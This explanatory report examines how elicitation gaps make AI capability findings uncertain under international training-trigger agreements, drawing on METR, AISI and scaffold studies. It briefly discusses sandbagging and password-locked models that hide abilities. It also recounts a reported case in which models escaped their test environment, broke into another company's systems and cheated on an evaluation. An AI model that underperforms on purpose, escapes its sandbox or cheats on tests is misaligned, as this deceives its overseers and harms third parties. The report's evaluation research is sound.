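# Elicitation gaps as a source of doubt in international AI capability findings

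## What an elicitation gap is and why a capability finding depends on it

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show its full ability in a test. Testers can often raise the score by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, building software around it, training it a little further or letting it compute for longer. An elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. Developers already face doubt about this gap when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The doubt causes more difficulty under an international agreement that obliges its parties to halt or restrict AI training when a model reaches a set level of capability, called a training trigger. An authorised body must decide from test results whether a model has reached that level, and governments that distrust each other must accept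 its decision, called a capability finding.

Suppose an agreement sets its trigger at 50 solved tasks out of 100 network intrusions. An inspector tests a new model with a budget of 2 million tokens per task (tokens are the small units of text that models read and write), and it solves 35. A colleague repeats the test with 20 million tokens per task, changing nothing else, and the model solves 55. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that make it up, are the same in both runs. Only the second result reaches the trigger, so it is unclear what the inspector should report.

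"Below the trigger" is true of the first run but not of the model, yet the inspector would have reported it in good faith if nobody had paid for the second run. The model might also score above 55 with 200 million tokens, which nobody has tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes the general point that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration. The inspector should therefore at least report the budget, tools and prompts with the score. But the parties also need a finding about the model itself, because that is what their agreement restricts.

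### What a success shows and what a failure shows

Some notation helps here. Let M be the measured score, T the threshold at which the trigger sits, and C the attainable capability, meaning the score the same model would reach with the best elicitation that counts for the decision. The elicitation gap is C − M. In the example M is 35 on the first run, T is 50 and C is at least 55, so the gap is at least 20 points. A finding of "not reached" is correct only if C is below T, which is the same as

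C − M < T − M.

The inspector knows that the right-hand side is 15 points, give or take some sampling noise, but the left-hand side contains the one quantity that nobody has measured. This matters more the closer the model came to the threshold. A finding of "not reached" would still hold for a model that scored 5 even if the gap were 40 points, while a gap of 2 points would be enough to overturn it for a model that scored 48.

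Many evaluators express M and T as time horizons instead of task counts, and the same logic applies. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show the limit of its ability, because testers have no principled method for telling whether they have brought out everything it can do. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error in software. When a project called Naptime put different software around the same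 model, the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Failures still carry some information. Barnett and Thiergart claim only that a failure is not *on its own* strong evidence of a missing capability. The evidence improves if testers look at why the model failed. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed guidelines that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Refusals on ethical grounds and bugs that cut off the task instructions are "spurious", because a small repair removes them. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is "real", because it has no obvious fix. Tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task may do harm on another, fall in between. Testers repair every spurious failure, make a good-faith effort to fix the others using a separate set of practice tasks,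 and count the remaining failures against the model. Those remaining failures are better evidence of a missing capability than failures that no one has tried to fix, but it is unclear how much better, since METR had not yet run a full evaluation in this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

Elicitation is harder when a model has an ability but does not display it when prompted. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reproduced this situation by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A developer could deliberately hide a model's abilities in a similar way. A model might also underperform strategically when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

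Repeating the test does not close the gap either. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) advises testers who want to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold to keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or else to treat the model as above it. This is sound practice against chance variation, but a thousand runs at 2 million tokens would only make the inspector's figure of 35 more precise.

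Under-elicitation is testing with too little or the wrong elicitation, which makes the result too low. Rule-makers have two main ways to deal with it. An elicitation margin is an amount they add to the measured result, or subtract from the threshold, to allow for the gap. A rule-out standard requires precautions unless testing shows that the model lacks the capability.

### Where the missing capability comes from

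Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the term post-training enhancement for any improvement that someone makes after a model's main training. They found such enhancements cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% of the original training, and they pointed out that a wide range of actors could therefore make them. For a capability finding, five sources matter most:

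- A scaffold is software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory, and a poor one can make a capable model lose track of a long task.
- Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access let the model run code and look things up instead of working everything out in text.
- Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on chosen examples, which can remove refusals or teach the model to use its tools properly.
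- Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, often counted in tokens, and testers can spend it on longer reasoning or on many attempts from which they keep the best.
- Later post-training is the developer's own continued work on the same base model after the test, for instance to make it better at following instructions or acting independently.

All of these involve prompting. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists worked examples in the instructions, useful documents and a request to "think step-by-step" as typical methods.

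### Three gaps, depending on who does the eliciting

The definition of C contained a loose phrase, "the best elicitation that counts", which published definitions fill in differently. METR's guidelines aim at what is reachable with "plausible amounts" of post-training enhancement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the amount of elicitation that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but concedes that the result can always be improved further, so there is no clear boundary for how much effort is enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, adds in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious actors differ widely in technique, subject knowledge and access to computation. C therefore depends on both the model and the skill, access, budget and time of the person using it,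 and an agreement that leaves these open has not really defined its trigger.

At least three different gaps hide in the single expression C − M.

The testing gap is the additional capability that better testing would show today on the same model. Under METR's protocol, the practical question is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. An inspector can narrow this gap by working harder or by handing the model to a second team.

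The outsider gap is what outsiders could add if they held the model's weights. A thief with the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards and keep experimenting until the money runs out. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse risks, evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can do this with privileges that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose most of that advantage if the weights leak, and they may never have had it against a state with large resources.

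The developer gap is the capability the developer could add before the next test. In its report on measuring post-training enhancements, METR (2024) names such improvement, together with malicious or reckless outsiders, as a reason for a safety margin. The size of this gap depends partly on how long the developer has before that test. It does not include gains from a larger training run, which produces a different model. METR's protocol lists further scaling and further elicitation effort as separate adjustments.

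The three gaps need different remedies, because better inspectors do little about stolen weights and good security does nothing about a developer's next upgrade. For a training trigger, the testing gap and the developer gap seem more pressing, because they exist even if nobody steals the weights. All three gaps cover only what people could bring out of a model, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered. If an agreement exists to prevent that danger, even a perfect estimate of what the most skilled attacker could achieve may be too low.

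### When the score is too high

So far M has served as a lower bound on C, but it is one only if the model's successes are genuine. Otherwise, the score can exceed the model's real ability.

One way is cheating. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the case. A score obtained this way does not measure ability on the assigned tasks, but the break-in is fairly good evidence of hacking ability. An inspector judging a cyber trigger who discarded the whole run would lose the best evidence in it.

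Models may also have seen the answers in training. METR's guidelines list warning signs of this, such as a model quoting long passages of existing solutions verbatim, or writing a working program without any debugging when the task normally takes several rounds of it. METR asks testers for specific evidence of this kind before they exclude a high score. Without that requirement, a developer who wanted a low result could dismiss every inconvenient success as memorised.

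Finally, test tasks can be simpler than real work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. These were separate studies, and a null result from 153 people does not rule out a modest effect, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a written test as a measure of what someone could carry out. Tests can also understate capability, because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, real settings may allow approaches that testers never tried.

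### What a wrong finding costs

A capability finding can therefore be wrong in two ways. If M < T ≤ C, the body clears a model that has reached the trigger. Training then continues past the point where the parties agreed to stop, and they may learn of the mistake only when somebody discovers a better elicitation technique. The Google DeepMind paper describes the same problem for deployment, where a later discovery can reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. By then it may be too late to fix the mistake, because nobody can recall weights that have left the developer's control.

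If C < T ≤ M, the body halts training over a capability that the model does not have. The developer loses time and money, its government may suspect that rivals engineered the result, and the next finding will be harder to enforce. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an imperfect parallel from June 2026. The US government directed the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The episode raised questions about the evidence and how anyone could review it. The dispute concerned a safeguard rather than a capability score, and the restriction stopped the use of the models, not training. But it shows how disruptive a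 restriction can be while the evidence for it is still in dispute.

METR's protocol suggests responding to a worrying score by pausing and building better tests before taking expensive action against risks that might not be present. METR also recognized that developers under pressure could design the new tests to produce the result they want.

### Who could make such a finding in December 2026

The inspector in the example is hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no international body has the authority to find that a model has reached a capability at which training must stop.

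The most detailed recent text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine states and nine companies signed on 9 November and the Government of the Netherlands published the next day. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format, but they leave oversight to national authorities. The declaration is non-binding (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*), and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

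The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is meant to give governments a shared evidence base for policy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That job falls well short of ruling on a particular model. Some leaders want something stronger. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a common framework within a year, with independent checks of advanced models. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the outcome as a political appeal and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington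 or Beijing.

Those two governments are holding separate talks with each other. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks are meant to share good practice in testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but it mentions no joint findings. President Trump has meanwhile declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) judges that the available ways of checking compliance vary in maturity and that arrangements both countries could accept need further research and testing. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, and Biometric Update lists the power to enforce any rules among the unsettled questions.

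## METR's GPT-4 experiment: what scaffolding, tools and post-training added

In March 2024 METR roughly estimated the size of the elicitation gap. Its example protocol suggested adding a safety margin. To work out how large that margin should be, its researchers built a series of increasingly strong agents on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran them all on the same tasks. An agent here means a model together with the scaffold that lets it act.

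### Six agents from one base model

The weakest agent used the raw GPT-4, as it stood after its main training, with an example of agent behaviour in the prompt. The next two used versions that OpenAI had post-trained: the first release and an update from June 2023. All three had the same simple scaffold, which let the model run Bash commands and Python code. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold around it in three steps:

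- It switched to OpenAI's chat format and standard syntax for calling tools.
- It added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision, and adjusted the prompts.
- It had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a version of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

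The 195 tasks came in 12 families. Some involved programming puzzles, faulty servers or a small machine learning experiment, but question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. METR kept the tasks out of its agent development, so the agents could not improve by fitting the test. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

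The raw model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks, and the June version succeeded on 30±6% with the same scaffold. METR gives this gain from OpenAI's post-training as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded figures, and compares it to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own tools, prompting and reward model raised success from 30±6% to 38±6%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

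METR's work may still have improved performance. If we treat the two error bars as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points, so anyone who uses 8 points as a margin is choosing the middle of a wide range.

The first gain is an example of the developer gap. It matters a lot for a training trigger, because an inspector deciding whether training may continue might only have an unfinished model to test. On these tasks, a raw model that looked nearly useless at 5% scored 30% after post-training. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act independently before they test it. The second gain is closer to the testing gap. METR took this gain as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned the model, but still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

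It is easier to make an agent worse with scaffolding than to make it better. METR also tested the same model with two openly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest agent. An inspector who chose a popular scaffold could have underestimated the model's capability without noticing.

### Why the figures may be too high or too low

The choice of tasks may have inflated the gains. METR looked for tasks that would be informative for its current agents, and kept some task families only after an agent built on the related GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at something in them. Tasks chosen this way tend to fall in the range where GPT-4 agents differ most. The researchers also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. A better prompt would probably have raised its 5% result and shrunk the first gain.

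The experiment may have underestimated the gains for other reasons. Its tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's earlier training may have targeted these less, which would leave more easy improvements. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and full access to the weights might have allowed substantially stronger results. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations of the tasks.

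These biases don't simply cancel, because weak prompting of the raw model affects only the 26-point gain, while limited access and missing techniques mostly affect the 8 points that METR added. A well-resourced team with access to the model's weights could plausibly have added more than 8 points.

### The elicitation guidelines

METR's sorting of failures into spurious, real and tradeoffs belongs to a longer procedure, which estimates what a moderate amount of elicitation would achieve without making evaluators do all of that work first:

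1. Evaluators fine-tune the model for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. They give it the best scaffold they have, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If several versions exist, they use the one that scores highest.
2. They run the agent on the practice tasks (the development set). They look for the most important causes of failure, repair what they can and run it again. They may stop once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. They may also stop after addressing the top five causes if new types keep appearing.
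3. They run the agent on the test set. When a spurious failure turns up, they fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They can treat tradeoffs the same way, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and then let the rest stand alongside the real failures.
4. They check the results for signs that something went wrong, and write a report that explains the failures.

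The option to count a failed run as a success is unusual, because the score can then include tasks that the model never finished. It could also change a result substantially. METR sorted 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged 78 of them spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs, so crediting every spurious failure would remove about half the failures from that sample.

Much therefore depends on which failures evaluators classify as spurious. METR offers some tests for spurious failures that stem from a model's habits. An attentive person with no subject knowledge should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and it should recur in the same direction. If an agent always underestimates how hard its tasks are, training can remove the habit, but if it errs both ways, it may have poor judgment. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to confirm that each failed run has an explanation and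 belongs in a permitted category. METR acknowledges that evaluators may still wrongly excuse a failure as spurious, or miss an easily fixed weakness that never shows up as a specific failure.

The validity checks in the last step catch different problems. Success should fall as tasks get harder, so a poor result on easy tasks suggests faulty elicitation, and a success on a very hard one may be a lucky guess. METR treats a drop in the score after evaluators exclude or rerun certain attempts as evidence of gaming. A much better score on the development set than on the test suggests that evaluators have fitted the agent to its practice tasks. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the result looks reasonable.

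Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. They don't have to prove that no such improvement exists, since METR concedes that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that brings large gains within a week. Ideally, a second team then tests the declaration by trying to beat the score.

### How the protocol uses a margin

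METR's example protocol converts test results into a time horizon and adjusts it before comparing it with a threshold. Tasks fall into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, according to how long they take a skilled human. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 those of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with each boundary four times the previous one. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is then

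H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model completes every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. This gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

Evaluators then add a margin to the score to allow for what might happen if the developer goes ahead, such as several months of further elicitation or a larger training run, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold. Suppose they think further post-training would add half a level to L (an invented figure, since METR gives none). That multiplies H by 4^0.5, or 2, which raises the horizon to about 3.4 hours. If the threshold were 3 hours, a model that measured well below it would now count as above it.

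METR refers readers to the GPT-4 experiment for rough estimates of the gap, but the experiment measured percentage points on a mixed set of tasks. These can't be converted directly into levels, so it is unclear where the half level would come from. METR suggested that similar experiments could measure how the horizon grows with elicitation effort. Without them, the protocol includes a margin but has no number for it. METR did offer a cautious cut-off of one hour, thinking that if a model's horizon was below that, even a fourfold scale-up was unlikely to bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

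METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. If a developer's own team cannot elicit much more in a month, METR regards that as "moderately good evidence" that others would need a large effort to get huge gains. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and progress in building agents may later make those gains easy. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

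The protocol also raises a problem for any agreement that relies on developers' own tests. A developer who wants a low score can get one by putting little effort into elicitation, without seeing the tasks in advance or tampering with the model. Models are usually trained to be helpful assistants, and METR expects such models to do very poorly on long independent tasks unless someone works to elicit more. METR suggests that outside evaluators could do all the elicitation or review the developer's report. It also considers a public statement by the developer, with whistleblowers as the safeguard, but rival governments would have little reason to rely on that.

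### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests, because 8 points on one benchmark may be a much bigger improvement than 8 on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an enhancement as the extra training computation that would have improved the model by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute F, without the enhancement.
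2. Measure its performance with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute F′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide F′ by F.

Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks for factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those benchmarks the fine-tuning helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. They also report that prompting Google's PaLM model to reason step by step, which requires no further training, improved its results on some mathematics problems more than a ninefold increase in training compute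 did.

Under an agreement that limits training compute, an enhancement with a gain of 5 lets a model trained on a fifth of the permitted compute match an unenhanced model trained at the limit, at least on the tasks in question. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5.

But the gains are often narrow. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even with access to a translation system. The ratio can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular benchmark, which makes even a small improvement look enormous. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers, which may have favoured flattering comparisons, and they found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from more recent models. The unit works worst for agents, where it would be most useful for capability findings. A bare language model cannot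 browse the web or run code, so no amount of extra training would give a meaningful F′.

Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when developers combine several enhancements for the same task, but they had too little data to tell, so no one can simply multiply the individual gains together. In a follow-up for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly enhancements improve over time. They also found the data insufficient and called for experiments, preferably on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

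### Newer comparisons of scaffolds

Researchers have since run some of the controlled tests that were missing in 2024. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. METR had taken 49 of its own tasks from GAIA. Starace registered his hypotheses in advance and tested each pairing of model and scaffold three times on each of 139 questions, which covered two levels of difficulty. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

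One scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Another, Planner-Actor-Rater, split the work among three roles, and the rater could send an answer back for revision. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions, excluding attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Starace calculated the gaps before rounding.

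| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

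The headline result, a 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, needs two qualifications. First, a software fault affected only the two planning scaffolds, and the gap falls to 14 points if the affected attempts are counted as wrong answers. Neither figure is obviously right, since the fault involved fetching web pages and may have affected some kinds of question more than others. Second, ReAct had different tools, with a full web browser instead of a search function and no text editor. The last column compares the two scaffolds that had the same tools, and the difference for Opus there is close to zero. Much of the 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work.

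Even the last column doesn't justify using the same allowance for every model. With identical tools, Haiku lost about half its score under one of the two scaffolds, Gemini gained 11 points from it, and GPT-5.5 showed no statistically clear difference. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds of Anthropic's models, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. All five models ran with extended reasoning switched off to save money, so even the best scores may fall short of what the models could do.

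Coding results suggest smaller differences, at least for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The narrower range combines two versions of Opus, so it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), a controlled comparison on two recent models, reports that the choice of scaffold changed the pass rate by at most 8 points but changed token use by a factor of 40. An inspector on a fixed budget could therefore finish with one scaffold but run out of tokens with another.

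METR has also checked whether its own scaffolds hold models back, and did not find that they do. Many people had suspected it because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe, METR's scaffold that proposes several actions and rates them. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

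One explanation is that the commercial products are designed for a human to check in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Under METR's guidelines, that looks like a spurious failure, and the researcher thought more prompting could moderately improve both products. A shortage of tokens seemed a less likely cause. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, but its time horizon barely changed when METR gave it 32 million.

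The comparison also left out GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit the Codex scaffold much better. The researcher doubted that it would more than double GPT-5's time horizon. That is reassuring for tracking the general trend in AI capabilities, but a model measured at 60% of a training trigger would cross it with a 70% increase.

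## The UK AI Security Institute's study of inference compute

Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR raised its token budget to 32 million, but a much wider test by AISI researchers found that raising an already large budget still affects scores on some kinds of task, though not on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and recorded how each score changed as the models used more tokens.

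### How the study worked

The main experiment covered six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six worked in the same simple ReAct scaffold, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues gave them three advantages that many evaluations don't:

- They set the budget at 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark.
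- They had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text it was handling passed 130,000 tokens. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so a long run would otherwise have to stop.
- They let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. The run ended early if another model judged that it had given the same answer three or more times in a row.

Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of the runs it received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer, and in the other five it learned whether each answer was correct. A run counted as a success if any answer in it was correct, even if the model later abandoned that answer, so the curves can't fall as the budget grows.

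The other two benchmarks test hacking. AISI had collected those results earlier under nearly the same conditions, but only with feedback. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. In these tasks, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

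### Large gains on some benchmarks, almost none on others

McFadyen and colleagues estimated the typical token budget in published evaluations of each benchmark to see whether evaluators usually stop too early. Where budgets varied, they measured the gain from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
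|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

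McFadyen and colleagues report the two large average gains as 11.7±11.0 and 11.9±10.4, so the spread is almost as big as the gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than 8 points, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. These figures are good evidence that tests with typical budgets can miss a lot of capability, but they are a poor basis for a standard elicitation margin.

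The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro depends on the starting token count. AISI reported in a July blog post, *More compute, more capability*, that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper's comparison starts at 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and 7.3 million for TerminalBench, so it leaves out most of that improvement. An evaluator working near the bottom of the published range would miss it. This could easily happen on TerminalBench, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to a 3.3-hour time limit and the median task allows only 15 minutes.

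The units probably differ too. The blog post gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but the paper reports a gain of only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. Since the curves can't fall as tokens increase, the two figures can't both be percentage points from the same data. The blog's percentages look like relative gains. A rise from 52% to 65%, for example, is a relative gain of 25% but a gain of 13 percentage points.

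Readers often can't tell which part of the range an evaluator used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget.

METR (2026) sensibly suggests that evaluators can report a plain score if more spending barely changes it, but need a measure that accounts for spending if it raises the score a lot. However, an inspector may have to pay for the larger budget to find out which case applies.

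Even a flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and all runs on HealthBench ended with part of the budget unused because the model was repeating itself. McFadyen and colleagues caution that another scaffold, or another way of dividing the tokens, might have brought larger gains.

They tested the second possibility by splitting the same total budget across ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any score above the median as a success, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was under 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. An inspector with a large total budget can therefore still under-elicit a model by dividing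 the budget badly between runs.

### The slope where the test stops

McFadyen and colleagues needed a way to tell whether a score was still rising when the tokens ran out. They used the slope at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2).

Here y(cap) is the score at the full token budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it, so the numerator is the gain from the last doubling. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.301, converts this into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. The institute called any slope below 1 point per tenfold increase weak.

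Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks within 5 million tokens and 46% within 10 million, where the test stops. If its score kept rising by 6 points per doubling, or about 20 points per tenfold increase, it would reach 66% at 100 million tokens. With a training trigger at 60%, an inspector would have measured a score below the trigger but predicted one above it.

That prediction would be a guess, because the slope depends on the few runs that succeeded late. If the scores came from 500 runs, 30 of them succeeded between 5 and 10 million tokens, and chance alone could plausibly have made that 20 or 40. The slope could then be anywhere from 13 to 27, and the predicted score from 59% to 73%.

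The line also can't continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100% before 10 billion tokens, and its slope doesn't show where the curve will bend. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still above the 1-point threshold at the cap, but McFadyen and colleagues thought their curves would probably flatten soon after the cap.

A slope of zero can mislead in the other direction. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An inspector who stopped at 20 million and counted only completed attacks would have measured zero for both the score and the slope. Counting the individual steps of the attack would have given an earlier warning.

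AISI is trying to develop better methods for forecasting performance at high budgets from lower-budget runs. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It lists the forecasting problem among its open questions.

### The hacking results

All ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, meaning that their success rates were rising by more than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is low, because two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens, out of 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks), would be enough to exceed it.

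*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), from AISI's earlier work with the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small for precise success rates.

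The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to separate those two rates reliably, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A finding about the April version would therefore have been out of date within weeks, which is an example of the developer gap.

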